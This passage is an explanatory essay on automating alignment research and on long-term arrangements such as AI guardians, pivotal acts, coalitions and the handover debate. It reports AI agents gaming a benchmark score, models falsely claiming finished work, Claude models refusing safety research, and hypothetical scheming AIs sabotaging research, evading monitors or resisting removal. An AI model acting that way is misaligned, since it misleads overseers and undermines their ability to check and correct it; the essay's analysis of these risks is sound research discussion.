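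Late 2026 looks like the early part of the sweet spot, at least for public models. Agents can do a lot of research, and those that attacked Hugging Face could not keep what they gained. Reports of internal models that are hard to control suggest that some companies may be further along.

### What to delegate first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. They judge some work by whether a metric improves, such as training speed. In normal science, they can run another experiment or check a proof. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they can only think hard about whether an argument is right. Conceptual research includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and part of alignment research, such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about a superintelligence.

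Much alignment research is closer to normal science. For instance, researchers can train a model to deceive and then test whether a new method detects the deception. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first and have the AI improve the methods for checking everything else. One such method is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone, perhaps by looking for flaws in another model's argument. Scalable oversight probably has limits. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine online crowdworkers reliably judging new work in string theory, however much help they had.

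Carlsmith's milestone is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same job. That makes it a sensible first target, but people would still have to know that they had reached it. An AI that only seemed to meet this standard would be worse than none, because people would rely on its work.

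### Results from 2026

The best evidence of what automated alignment researchers can do comes from two experiments at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than yourself. A small model judged, often wrongly, which of two chatbot answers was better, and the agents had to train a larger model using only those judgments. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct judgments.

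Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but a second method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In one case, they took the five questions they were least sure about and, for each one, changed only that answer, resubmitted the whole set, and used the score to tell which answer was correct.

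In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten common faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. The best-scoring method for each fault also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

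For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents did better on all seven. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

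The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The fixes also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The experiment's check for lost ability would have missed most drops smaller than about 11 points.

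Carlsmith's strategy depends on each generation of AI helping to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

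This result is encouraging, but the score comes from simulated conversations that another Claude model ran and graded. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious because OpenAI traced the behavior of its July agents to this kind of training.

Mathematics may be easier to delegate to AI. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes work by Resolution, a safety startup that is developing a mathematical theory of how AI models learn. A researcher and a group of agents planned a proof in 112 pages, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. If a proof passes the check, people don't have to trust the agents that wrote it, but they still have to judge whether the theorem describes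 real AI models well enough to help align them.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that even AIs that do research honestly could lead people into disaster. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. If that probability is high enough, people put the next generation to work, and it helps assess its successor. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and these chances are independent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

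An assessment can be badly wrong even if every experiment behind it is sound. In an invented example, a model starts with a 50% chance of being a schemer and passes ten tests. An honest model always passes, and a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is a schemer falls to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any schemer through, it falls only to about 9%. AI researchers built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, so flaws of this kind may become more common as AI does more of the research.

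Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that people will miss. AI trained on human approval learns to avoid only the mistakes that people notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models also often misreport difficult work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of cases.

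Scientists in other fields make mistakes too, and later experiments usually expose them. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light traveled through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

Checking the work by hand is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated brazenly to raise a score, and nobody could predict when.

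### Sabotage

A scheming AI would be a much worse helper than a careless one. It could hide the flaws that would expose it, or hold back its best safety ideas while still doing good work on capabilities. It could also corrupt its successor's training data so that the next model shared its aims. Carlsmith therefore sets a higher standard for checking AI that might be scheming.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage in GPT-5 and three Claude models, all from late 2025 or earlier. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help monitor or change an AI system, which in some cases was the model itself. They found no sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to help, particularly with research that would make AI less autonomous. Open refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage,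 but a model that refuses to do safety research isn't much use for this strategy.

A careful schemer might also have passed by behaving well unless it was sure nobody would catch it. When it could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36% of cases that it might be in a test, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Reviewers might not catch a saboteur either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that they have trouble even when they have a record of the whole project.

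Developers can still get some useful work from AI they don't trust. They can limit its access, have other models monitor it, and test these safeguards by having a team play the part of a malicious AI. Researchers call this AI control. It is easier to test than alignment because developers need to know only what a model could do if it tried, not its goals. But control weakens as AI becomes more capable than its monitors, and containing an AI safely doesn't make its research usable if people can't check it.

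MIRI's leaders don't trust unaligned AI with this work and think humans may have to enhance their own intelligence to do it themselves. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who object that a plan to let AI help align AI "never pays the cost of alignment". The experiments at Anthropic partly address this objection, since the agents solved problems that had a trustworthy score. The objection still applies to conceptual research, where nobody has such a score and people would already have to know that the AI was honest and had good judgment.

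### Continuing, pausing and handing over

An alignment roadmap from the *AI 2040* project considers what a responsible company should do if it leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and governments don't help. The roadmap, which is a rough draft, describes an AI takeover as arguably still the most likely outcome in this situation.

At first the company keeps making its AI more capable, because current AI can't do enough of the safety work. Once AI makes researchers about three times as fast, scheming becomes a serious concern and AI labor becomes very valuable for safety. If METR's tentative estimate for Anthropic is about right, Anthropic has already passed that point. The company continues, under increasingly strict control, until its AI is capable enough to run both AI development and safety research. It then stops making its AI more capable in general and uses most of its lead to find out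 whether it can trust the AI with that job, and to make the AI more trustworthy if it can't.

A company that pauses later can get more safety research out of each month of the pause. Suppose it can pause for six months. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, the company gets 18 months' worth of work at the old pace. If it waits until AI makes the research ten times as fast, it gets five years' worth. But it must keep control of increasingly capable systems until then, and people may take a long time to understand five years' worth of experiments.

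| Situation | The roadmap's advice |
|---|---|
| AI could run safety research, but nobody knows whether to trust it | Pause |
| Control methods will fail before AI gets that far | Consider pausing earlier, though some risk may be worth taking for a later pause |
| The company has an unusually long lead | Pause earlier |
| Rivals advance mainly by stealing the company's work | Slow down early, because this costs little of the lead |
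| Control still works, and safety research needs more capable AI | Continue past the usual stopping point |
| AI is trustworthy and has good enough judgment | Hand over |

Handoff is the point when people let trusted AI systems take over most safety research and decisions about their successors. The roadmap recommends it once AI can do all of this work better than people, because AI works so much faster that waiting for human approval would delay everything. The company should save part of its lead for after handoff, so that the AI does not have to align its own successor in a rush.

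Carlsmith does not think people have to hand alignment research over to AI once it can do that research at an expert level. People could watch the research as it happens and intervene only if they saw a problem, even if the AI was somewhat better at it than they were. This is safer than a handoff as long as they understand what they are watching, but it would offer little protection if they approved work because they had no time to read it.

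The roadmap predicts that companies will drift into a handoff without deciding on one. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic, where people check only a tiny share of what the agents do. A deliberate handoff would at least require someone to say what evidence justified it.

If the AI never became trustworthy enough, a company could let a rival overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever was ahead. Another option is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. An emulated researcher might think as fast as AI and still have human values. The roadmap puts this three to five years away even with powerful AI and enormous funding, so it would require a much longer pause than one company could sustain.

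### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI can also strengthen the world's defences, which makes an unaligned AI less dangerous whoever built it. Computer security is the most advanced example. The usual way to look for flaws in a program is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what makes it crash. This finds many flaws but can't show that none remain. A 16-byte input has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

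Formal verification replaces these trials with a mathematical proof that covers all possible inputs. It used to take years of expert work, which made it too expensive for almost everyone, as Smith (2026) explains in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

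Claude started from existing fuzzing tests for these libraries. Software turned each test into a precise mathematical statement that the program would not crash, and Claude wrote the proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read files, allowed certain inputs to overwrite the wrong part of memory.

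These proofs avoid the main problem with automated alignment research, because a separate program called Rocq checks every line. A false proof should still fail if Claude is careless or malicious. But the guarantee covers only the statement proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits: 239 specific ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A program that sends a password to the wrong person without crashing could satisfy such a proof.

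Proofs like these would have stopped only part of the July attack. They might have revealed some of the flaws the agents used, but they can't protect a login that its owner has left exposed. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and using other methods for larger programs and for organizations that need protection soon. A small library that thousands of programs share is a good place to start, because one proof protects all of them once they install the verified version.

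Attackers can use the same AI as defenders, and Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. A company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, according to a headline on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). The head start lasts until others have a similar model. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. A head start is most useful if defenders can both fix software and get people to install the fixes.

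### Defence against engineered diseases

Carlsmith suggests that AI could help develop cheap, rapid tests and better protective equipment, improve disease surveillance, and speed up vaccine development. He also mentions far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs in occupied rooms without harming people.

Some of these measures would work against a disease that nobody had seen before. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects three others on average. If better masks and cleaner air each halved transmission independently, the average would fall to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink. This would work even if an attacker had designed the virus to evade vaccines. But the measures would have to cover the places where most infections happen.

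AI can speed up designing these measures far more than putting them into use. People still have to test a lamp or vaccine, build factories to make it and persuade the public to accept it, so it is best to begin well before anyone needs them.

### Forecasting and negotiation

Better forecasts could help companies and governments see when the next system is likely to be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is a promising job for AI because the outcomes eventually become known, and developers can use them to train and test it. This works best for events that happen often. An AI could learn from thousands of past forecasts about elections or product launches, but it would have no past cases of superintelligence to learn from.

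AI could also help rivals reach agreements by searching for terms that both sides prefer to a race, or by designing better ways to check their promises. The *AI 2040* roadmap suggests an AI inspector that examines everything in a data center but reports only whether the owner has complied. This could make treaty inspections less likely to become mass surveillance. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

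People will need more help from AI if technology speeds up but their own decision-making doesn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the technological and political changes of the past century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

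An AI adviser could read the intelligence reports in those 20 minutes and suggest a reply, but the leader would hardly have time to check its advice. A tool that people have used and tested for years would be much safer than one they first relied on in a crisis, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building and adopting such tools now.

### Defensive acceleration

All these projects are examples of what Bostrom in 2002 called differential technology development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, the world is much safer if a vaccine platform arrives before a new kind of biological weapon. Society might end up with both in either case, but the order could affect whether it survives.

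Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in 2023 under the name d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. Buterin wants people to speed up the development of protective technologies, especially those that don't require trust in a central authority. Systems that clean the air fit this description better than a worldwide surveillance system, though either might help stop a pandemic.

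Carlsmith's strategy overlaps with Buterin's but focuses more narrowly on keeping control of AI. Some of its methods are also much less decentralized, such as monitoring devices on chips, cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, in the extreme case, military enforcement. He calls this one of the scariest uses of AI for safety. A government could turn such tools against its critics much more easily than it could a purely defensive technology such as a better face mask.

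Safety work can also make AI more capable. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to raise safety scores could try to raise programming or persuasion scores if given different tests. When Sonnet 5 helped train an early version of Opus 4.8, one AI improved a more capable one, which is the central step in recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith also worries that companies will use the promise of AI-assisted safety as an excuse for building dangerous systems, and that people will become complacent about work they still have to do themselves.

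The objection is stronger for some projects than for others. A proof that a software library won't crash does little to bring superintelligence closer, whereas a general-purpose research agent might do a lot. But AI companies are already building research agents for their own purposes, so refusing to use them for safety would mostly slow safety work. The case for using them is strongest when something else restrains capabilities research. California's SB 27, for example, would exempt safety research from its waiting period. Without such a rule, a company under competitive pressure will probably give most of its AI labor to capabilities.

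### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on alignment. They accept that working on some problems now could be wasteful if aligned superintelligence arrived soon, because it might solve them faster and better than people could. But some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and others will come later but can only be addressed beforehand.

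A problem can probably wait for aligned superintelligence if it couldn't do permanent damage before then and waiting wouldn't remove the best solution. An example might be defending against a weapon so advanced that only a superintelligence could invent it. People today don't know what the weapon would be, and an aligned superintelligence would be far better at designing the defence. This assumes that the aligned system comes first, or at least soon enough to build the defence before somebody uses the weapon.

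An agreement to share power after AGI has to be made before anyone wins the race to build it. While several companies and countries might still win, each has a reason to accept limits on the winner, because the winner could be someone else. Once one of them controls a superintelligence, it has much less to gain from an agreement and may be able to ignore everyone who wants one. A superintelligence aligned only with its owner would help the owner refuse an agreement, even though it could draft excellent terms.

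## What could end the danger, and who would hold the power

Safety research and better defences lower the risk only while people maintain them. The transition period ends when there is protection that will last for a very long time. That protection would have to stop dangerous AI wherever anyone builds it, without becoming a tyranny.

The first two requirements are stricter than they sound. Suppose people try to build or release a catastrophic AI ten times a year, and an enforcement system stops 99.9% of the attempts. Over a century, it would have a 63% chance of missing at least one. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, an arrangement could have no more than about a 1 in 9,500 chance of breaking down in any one year, and no government or treaty has a record of such reliability.

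The third requirement conflicts with the other two. The power to inspect every large computer and overrule any state would be useful to a tyrant, and people could not escape a protection that nobody can dismantle. The main candidates for this protection are a single guardian AI, a coalition that enforces common rules, a world of many AIs that check one another, and a lasting ban on superintelligence.

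### One guardian

A guardian is an AI or institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world. Discussions of guardians usually start with the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could be one if it told its followers to favor each other and they could check who was following it, because holdouts would then gain by joining.

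A singleton need not run people's lives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that people would hardly notice, because it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else to them. A singleton's great advantage is that it could end arms races and similar contests that no participant can stop alone. Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have already grown from bands to states to international institutions.

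The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a temporary guardian. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and controlling a huge number of robots. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly making itself smarter, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would block technologies that threatened its work. It would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel picked arbitrarily. Meanwhile, people would work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

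Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that mass destruction keeps getting easier, and that people are losing the ability to watch for it. He also argues that a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable, and that a nanny AI would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stayed friendly. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the last premise because they think building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

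They are probably right about most of the problems. The nanny isn't supposed to redesign itself, so it avoids the hard problem of keeping its goals intact while doing so. But for two centuries it would still have to interpret its instructions as people meant them, in situations nobody foresaw. Goertzel admits this has no perfect solution, and would tell the nanny to listen when thoughtful people said it had misunderstood its goals. He also concedes that a nanny would be harder to make from an AI whose designers poorly understood its inner workings. He expected engineers to write goals explicitly into the first AGI. Today's leading models instead learn their behavior in training, and that behavior can stray far from what the developer wanted, as it did with OpenAI's agents in July.

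Retiring the nanny would also be difficult. To prepare a successor, people would have to study AI smarter than the nanny, which is the kind of technology that could threaten its work. The nanny would therefore decide which research to allow. In his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a nanny meant to prevent superintelligence forever. A temporary nanny that was too cautious about its successor would also prevent superintelligence forever.

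### One decisive act, or a shared process

Yudkowsky and MIRI have proposed using early AGI for a pivotal act, one decisive action that prevents anyone from building unaligned AI later. Yudkowsky's example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI (*AGI Ruin*, quoted in Critch 2022, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*). Stopping every careless company and open-source project takes a lot of power, and Yudkowsky concludes that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act.

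A single act would not provide lasting protection. People could rebuild the chip factories within years, and somebody would have to destroy the new chips too. The group that carried out the act would therefore have to become a guardian or hand the job to one.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that the world needs to change course but does not want one company to force the change. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Other companies would fear an attack on their property and perhaps their staff, so they would hurry to get AGI first. The company planning the act would have to hire people willing to invade its rivals' systems, and those people might turn on the company if they disagreed with it. Once these employees had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

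Critch also objects that even if the world must stop unsafe AGI projects, as the usual argument says, the first company to build AGI does not have to do this itself. It could show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments write rules. Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to disable a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to plan them.

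The alternative is a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. Critch's example is an "AI immune system". Developers would make the internet far more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that seemed to be running rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices and install them in their own territory. Critch argues that this is safer and more practical than one company acting alone, but does not predict that it would succeed.

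Yudkowsky asks who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused to take part. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are, and he thinks Critch's plan sounds milder mainly because it is vague. Another commenter doubts that the network could be secure, because it would need complex software to recognize rogue AI, and the rogue AI might hack that software. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on computers in another country.

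The deeper disagreement is over whether governments can be persuaded. One reader told Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because the people who consider a pivotal act have no way to make the United Nations care. Events in 2026 partly support Critch. Executives of rival companies signed the White House accord within months of the attack on Hugging Face, though a pivotal process would require far more from governments.

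### Coalitions, rival AIs and bans

A coalition of states, or of AIs acting for them, could enforce common rules without giving anyone sole command. Requiring more votes to use force would make misuse less likely but inaction more likely. Suppose a coalition has five members, each with an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse the enforcement system and an independent 10% chance of refusing to act in a real emergency. If force requires three votes, the chance of misuse and the chance of failing to act in an emergency are both about 0.9%. Requiring four votes lowers the chance of misuse to 0.05% but raises the chance of inaction to about 8%.

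Either rule is much better than a single guardian with a 10% chance of each kind of failure. But the advantage disappears if the members are not independent. If all five rely on copies of the same AI model, one hidden fault could corrupt them all at once.

*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the view of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge of many AIs. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak thinks the world is not on course for this. This approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak knows of no good way to set one. A world without a guardian also faces competitive pressures that could push people aside even if no AI rebelled.

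A ban on superintelligence requires less of AI than the other ways of ending the danger. Mowshowitz calls it the only alternative he knows of to putting AI in charge that isn't at least as bad. But as the computing power needed to build superintelligence falls, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary offices and homes as well as data centers, and enforcing the ban would begin to require a guardian's powers.

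| Form of protection | Stopping dangerous AI everywhere | Lasting | Avoiding tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian AI | The best chance, if it stays far ahead of everyone else | Very likely, but so would its mistakes | The worst, because nobody could remove it |
| A coalition with common rules | Good, if every major power joins and it can act quickly | Doubtful, because members may fall out | Good, while members stay independent |
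| Many AIs that check one another | Doubtful, since a single failure might be enough | Only while the defenders stay ahead | Good at first, though one side could win |
| A ban on superintelligence | Good, while building it takes large data centers | Harder as chips and algorithms improve | Good at first, worse as inspections spread |

None of the four options does well on every test. For the next decade or two, the best is probably a ban enforced by a coalition, because people could still change it if it went wrong. A ban would give safety research more time but would not end the danger. The guardian is the only one that might end it, but it would also be the hardest to undo.

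### Who the guardian obeys

Even a perfectly aligned guardian could concentrate power, because someone has to choose what it obeys. If a company builds one that obeys its chief executive, one person commands a force nobody can resist. If the guardian obeys the company's home government, other countries have no say, and that government could use it to stay in office. If it obeys a worldwide majority, it might help that majority persecute everyone else. Goertzel's nanny has this last weakness, since it holds back only when a strong majority would object.

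Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom have refused orders or changed sides. A guardian with its own robots would not need these people. That would remove one of the oldest limits on power, and the more obedient the guardian was, the less of that limit would remain.

Founders could give the guardian a single job, such as shutting down unauthorized superintelligence projects, and keep it out of courts, elections and the economy. They could also divide control among several countries, or have its authority expire unless people renewed it. But divided control slows the response to an emergency, and an expiry date could leave the world unprotected. Limits on the guardian's powers would be hard to enforce, because nothing else would be strong enough to stop it from exceeding them.

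Bostrom warns that a state, a small elite or even one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm others or take most of the world's resources. A singleton that people had agreed on before anyone gained such a lead could share the benefits more fairly.

The economist Robin Hanson worries about both the power a permanent guardian would have and the stagnation that could follow. Institutions tend to decay, and competition replaces those that stop working well, but a world authority has no competitors. Bostrom writes that today, if a country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and useful ideas arrive from abroad. None of this could correct a bad singleton, and advanced surveillance might let it last forever.

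Bostrom suggests that a wise guardian could keep many different societies going within its borders, so that people could compare them and move between them. But the guardian would still decide which experiments were too dangerous to allow. Hanson's work also gives a reason to think that competition can do lasting damage of its own. Bostrom cites a 1998 model of Hanson's which predicts that, without a singleton, rival colonists would waste the resources of space in a race to claim them.

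### The November 2026 dispute

If no person or government seems fit to command a guardian, one answer is to let a superintelligence use its own judgment. Critics call this view handoverism. It goes further than handing safety research to trusted AI, because people would give up control over the direction of society.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it would be good. In November OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

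Scott Alexander has defended one version of handover. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) doubts that people could ever be satisfied that an AI was fully aligned. Teslo also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different future, but that he saw no alternative to handover once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

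The dispute reached the heads of the companies on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people who knew of the discussions and reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he had suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and distribute resources in some future economy. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

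Rival executives had been criticizing the idea of handing control to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Elon Musk is more pessimistic and expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors".

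Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He has mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which could save many lives. He said it might be necessary to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

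He then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

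Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz considers the original report uncharitable and thinks the reply fits what Amodei has consistently said in public. But he thinks neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence.

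Amodei and Altman have stated similar positions, and both run companies that sell increasingly independent AI. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public the week before, so every party had commercial reasons to choose its words carefully. The evidence does not establish that Amodei secretly favors a handover. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer, because opposing a handover does not prevent one if companies keep giving AI more of the work that determines what happens next.

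Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but a guardian would blur it. To protect the internet from rogue AI, the guardian would have to decide whose computers to shut down, and perhaps which governments to defy. Whether people can reverse the decision to deploy it matters more. A car company can recall self-driving cars that turn out to be dangerous, but nobody could recall a guardian that had been told to resist every attempt to remove it.

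### Whether the risk would fall

Even a good arrangement for AI might leave other dangers in place. Carl Shulman expects these too to last only a few centuries, for reasons listed in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop engineered diseases, and countries outside a nuclear war could survive its effects on the climate. Factories would need only short supply chains, so production could recover quickly after a disaster, and space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth.

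Shulman's last two reasons depend on AI. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a treaty for billions of years. The world would probably move between arrangements until it reached one stable enough to last. The physical defences are plausible, but they would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people into space. The fall in AI risk therefore depends mainly on the last two reasons, which both require something like a guardian or a lasting coalition.

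The argument from stability also does not favor good outcomes over bad ones. Suppose that in each century the world has a 10% chance of settling into a safe and free order, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny. One of these eventually happens, and the chance that it is the safe and free order is 10/(10 + 5 + 5), or 50%. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it faced almost no risk of extinction.

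David Thorstad asks a different question in *High risk, low reward*, which is how much the size of the later fall matters. Many people who work on existential risk hold that reducing it today is enormously valuable, because so many future lives depend on it. Thorstad shows that this does not follow simply from the risk being high. Suppose every century is equally valuable and the chance of extinction is *r* in each one, forever. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. If people remove all the risk from the present century, it becomes 1/*r*, so the gain is

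1/*r* − (1 − *r*)/*r* = 1.

The gain from protecting this century is one century, however large the risk is, because the same danger returns in the next. The gain can be much larger only if the risk falls soon afterwards, and by a very large amount. The table gives the gain when the risk is 20% per century until it falls.

| When the risk falls | Gain if it falls to 1% per century | Gain if it falls to 0.01% per century |
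|---|---|---|
| After 2 centuries | 16 centuries | 1,600 centuries |
| After 20 centuries | 1.3 centuries | 30 centuries |
| After 50 centuries | 1 century | 1 century |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has almost no chance of reaching the safe period, so how safe that period would be hardly matters. If the danger ends soon but the risk falls only to 1% per century, the gain is large but far from astronomical. A risk of 0.01% per century is about one in a million per year, which would be very hard for any political arrangement to achieve.

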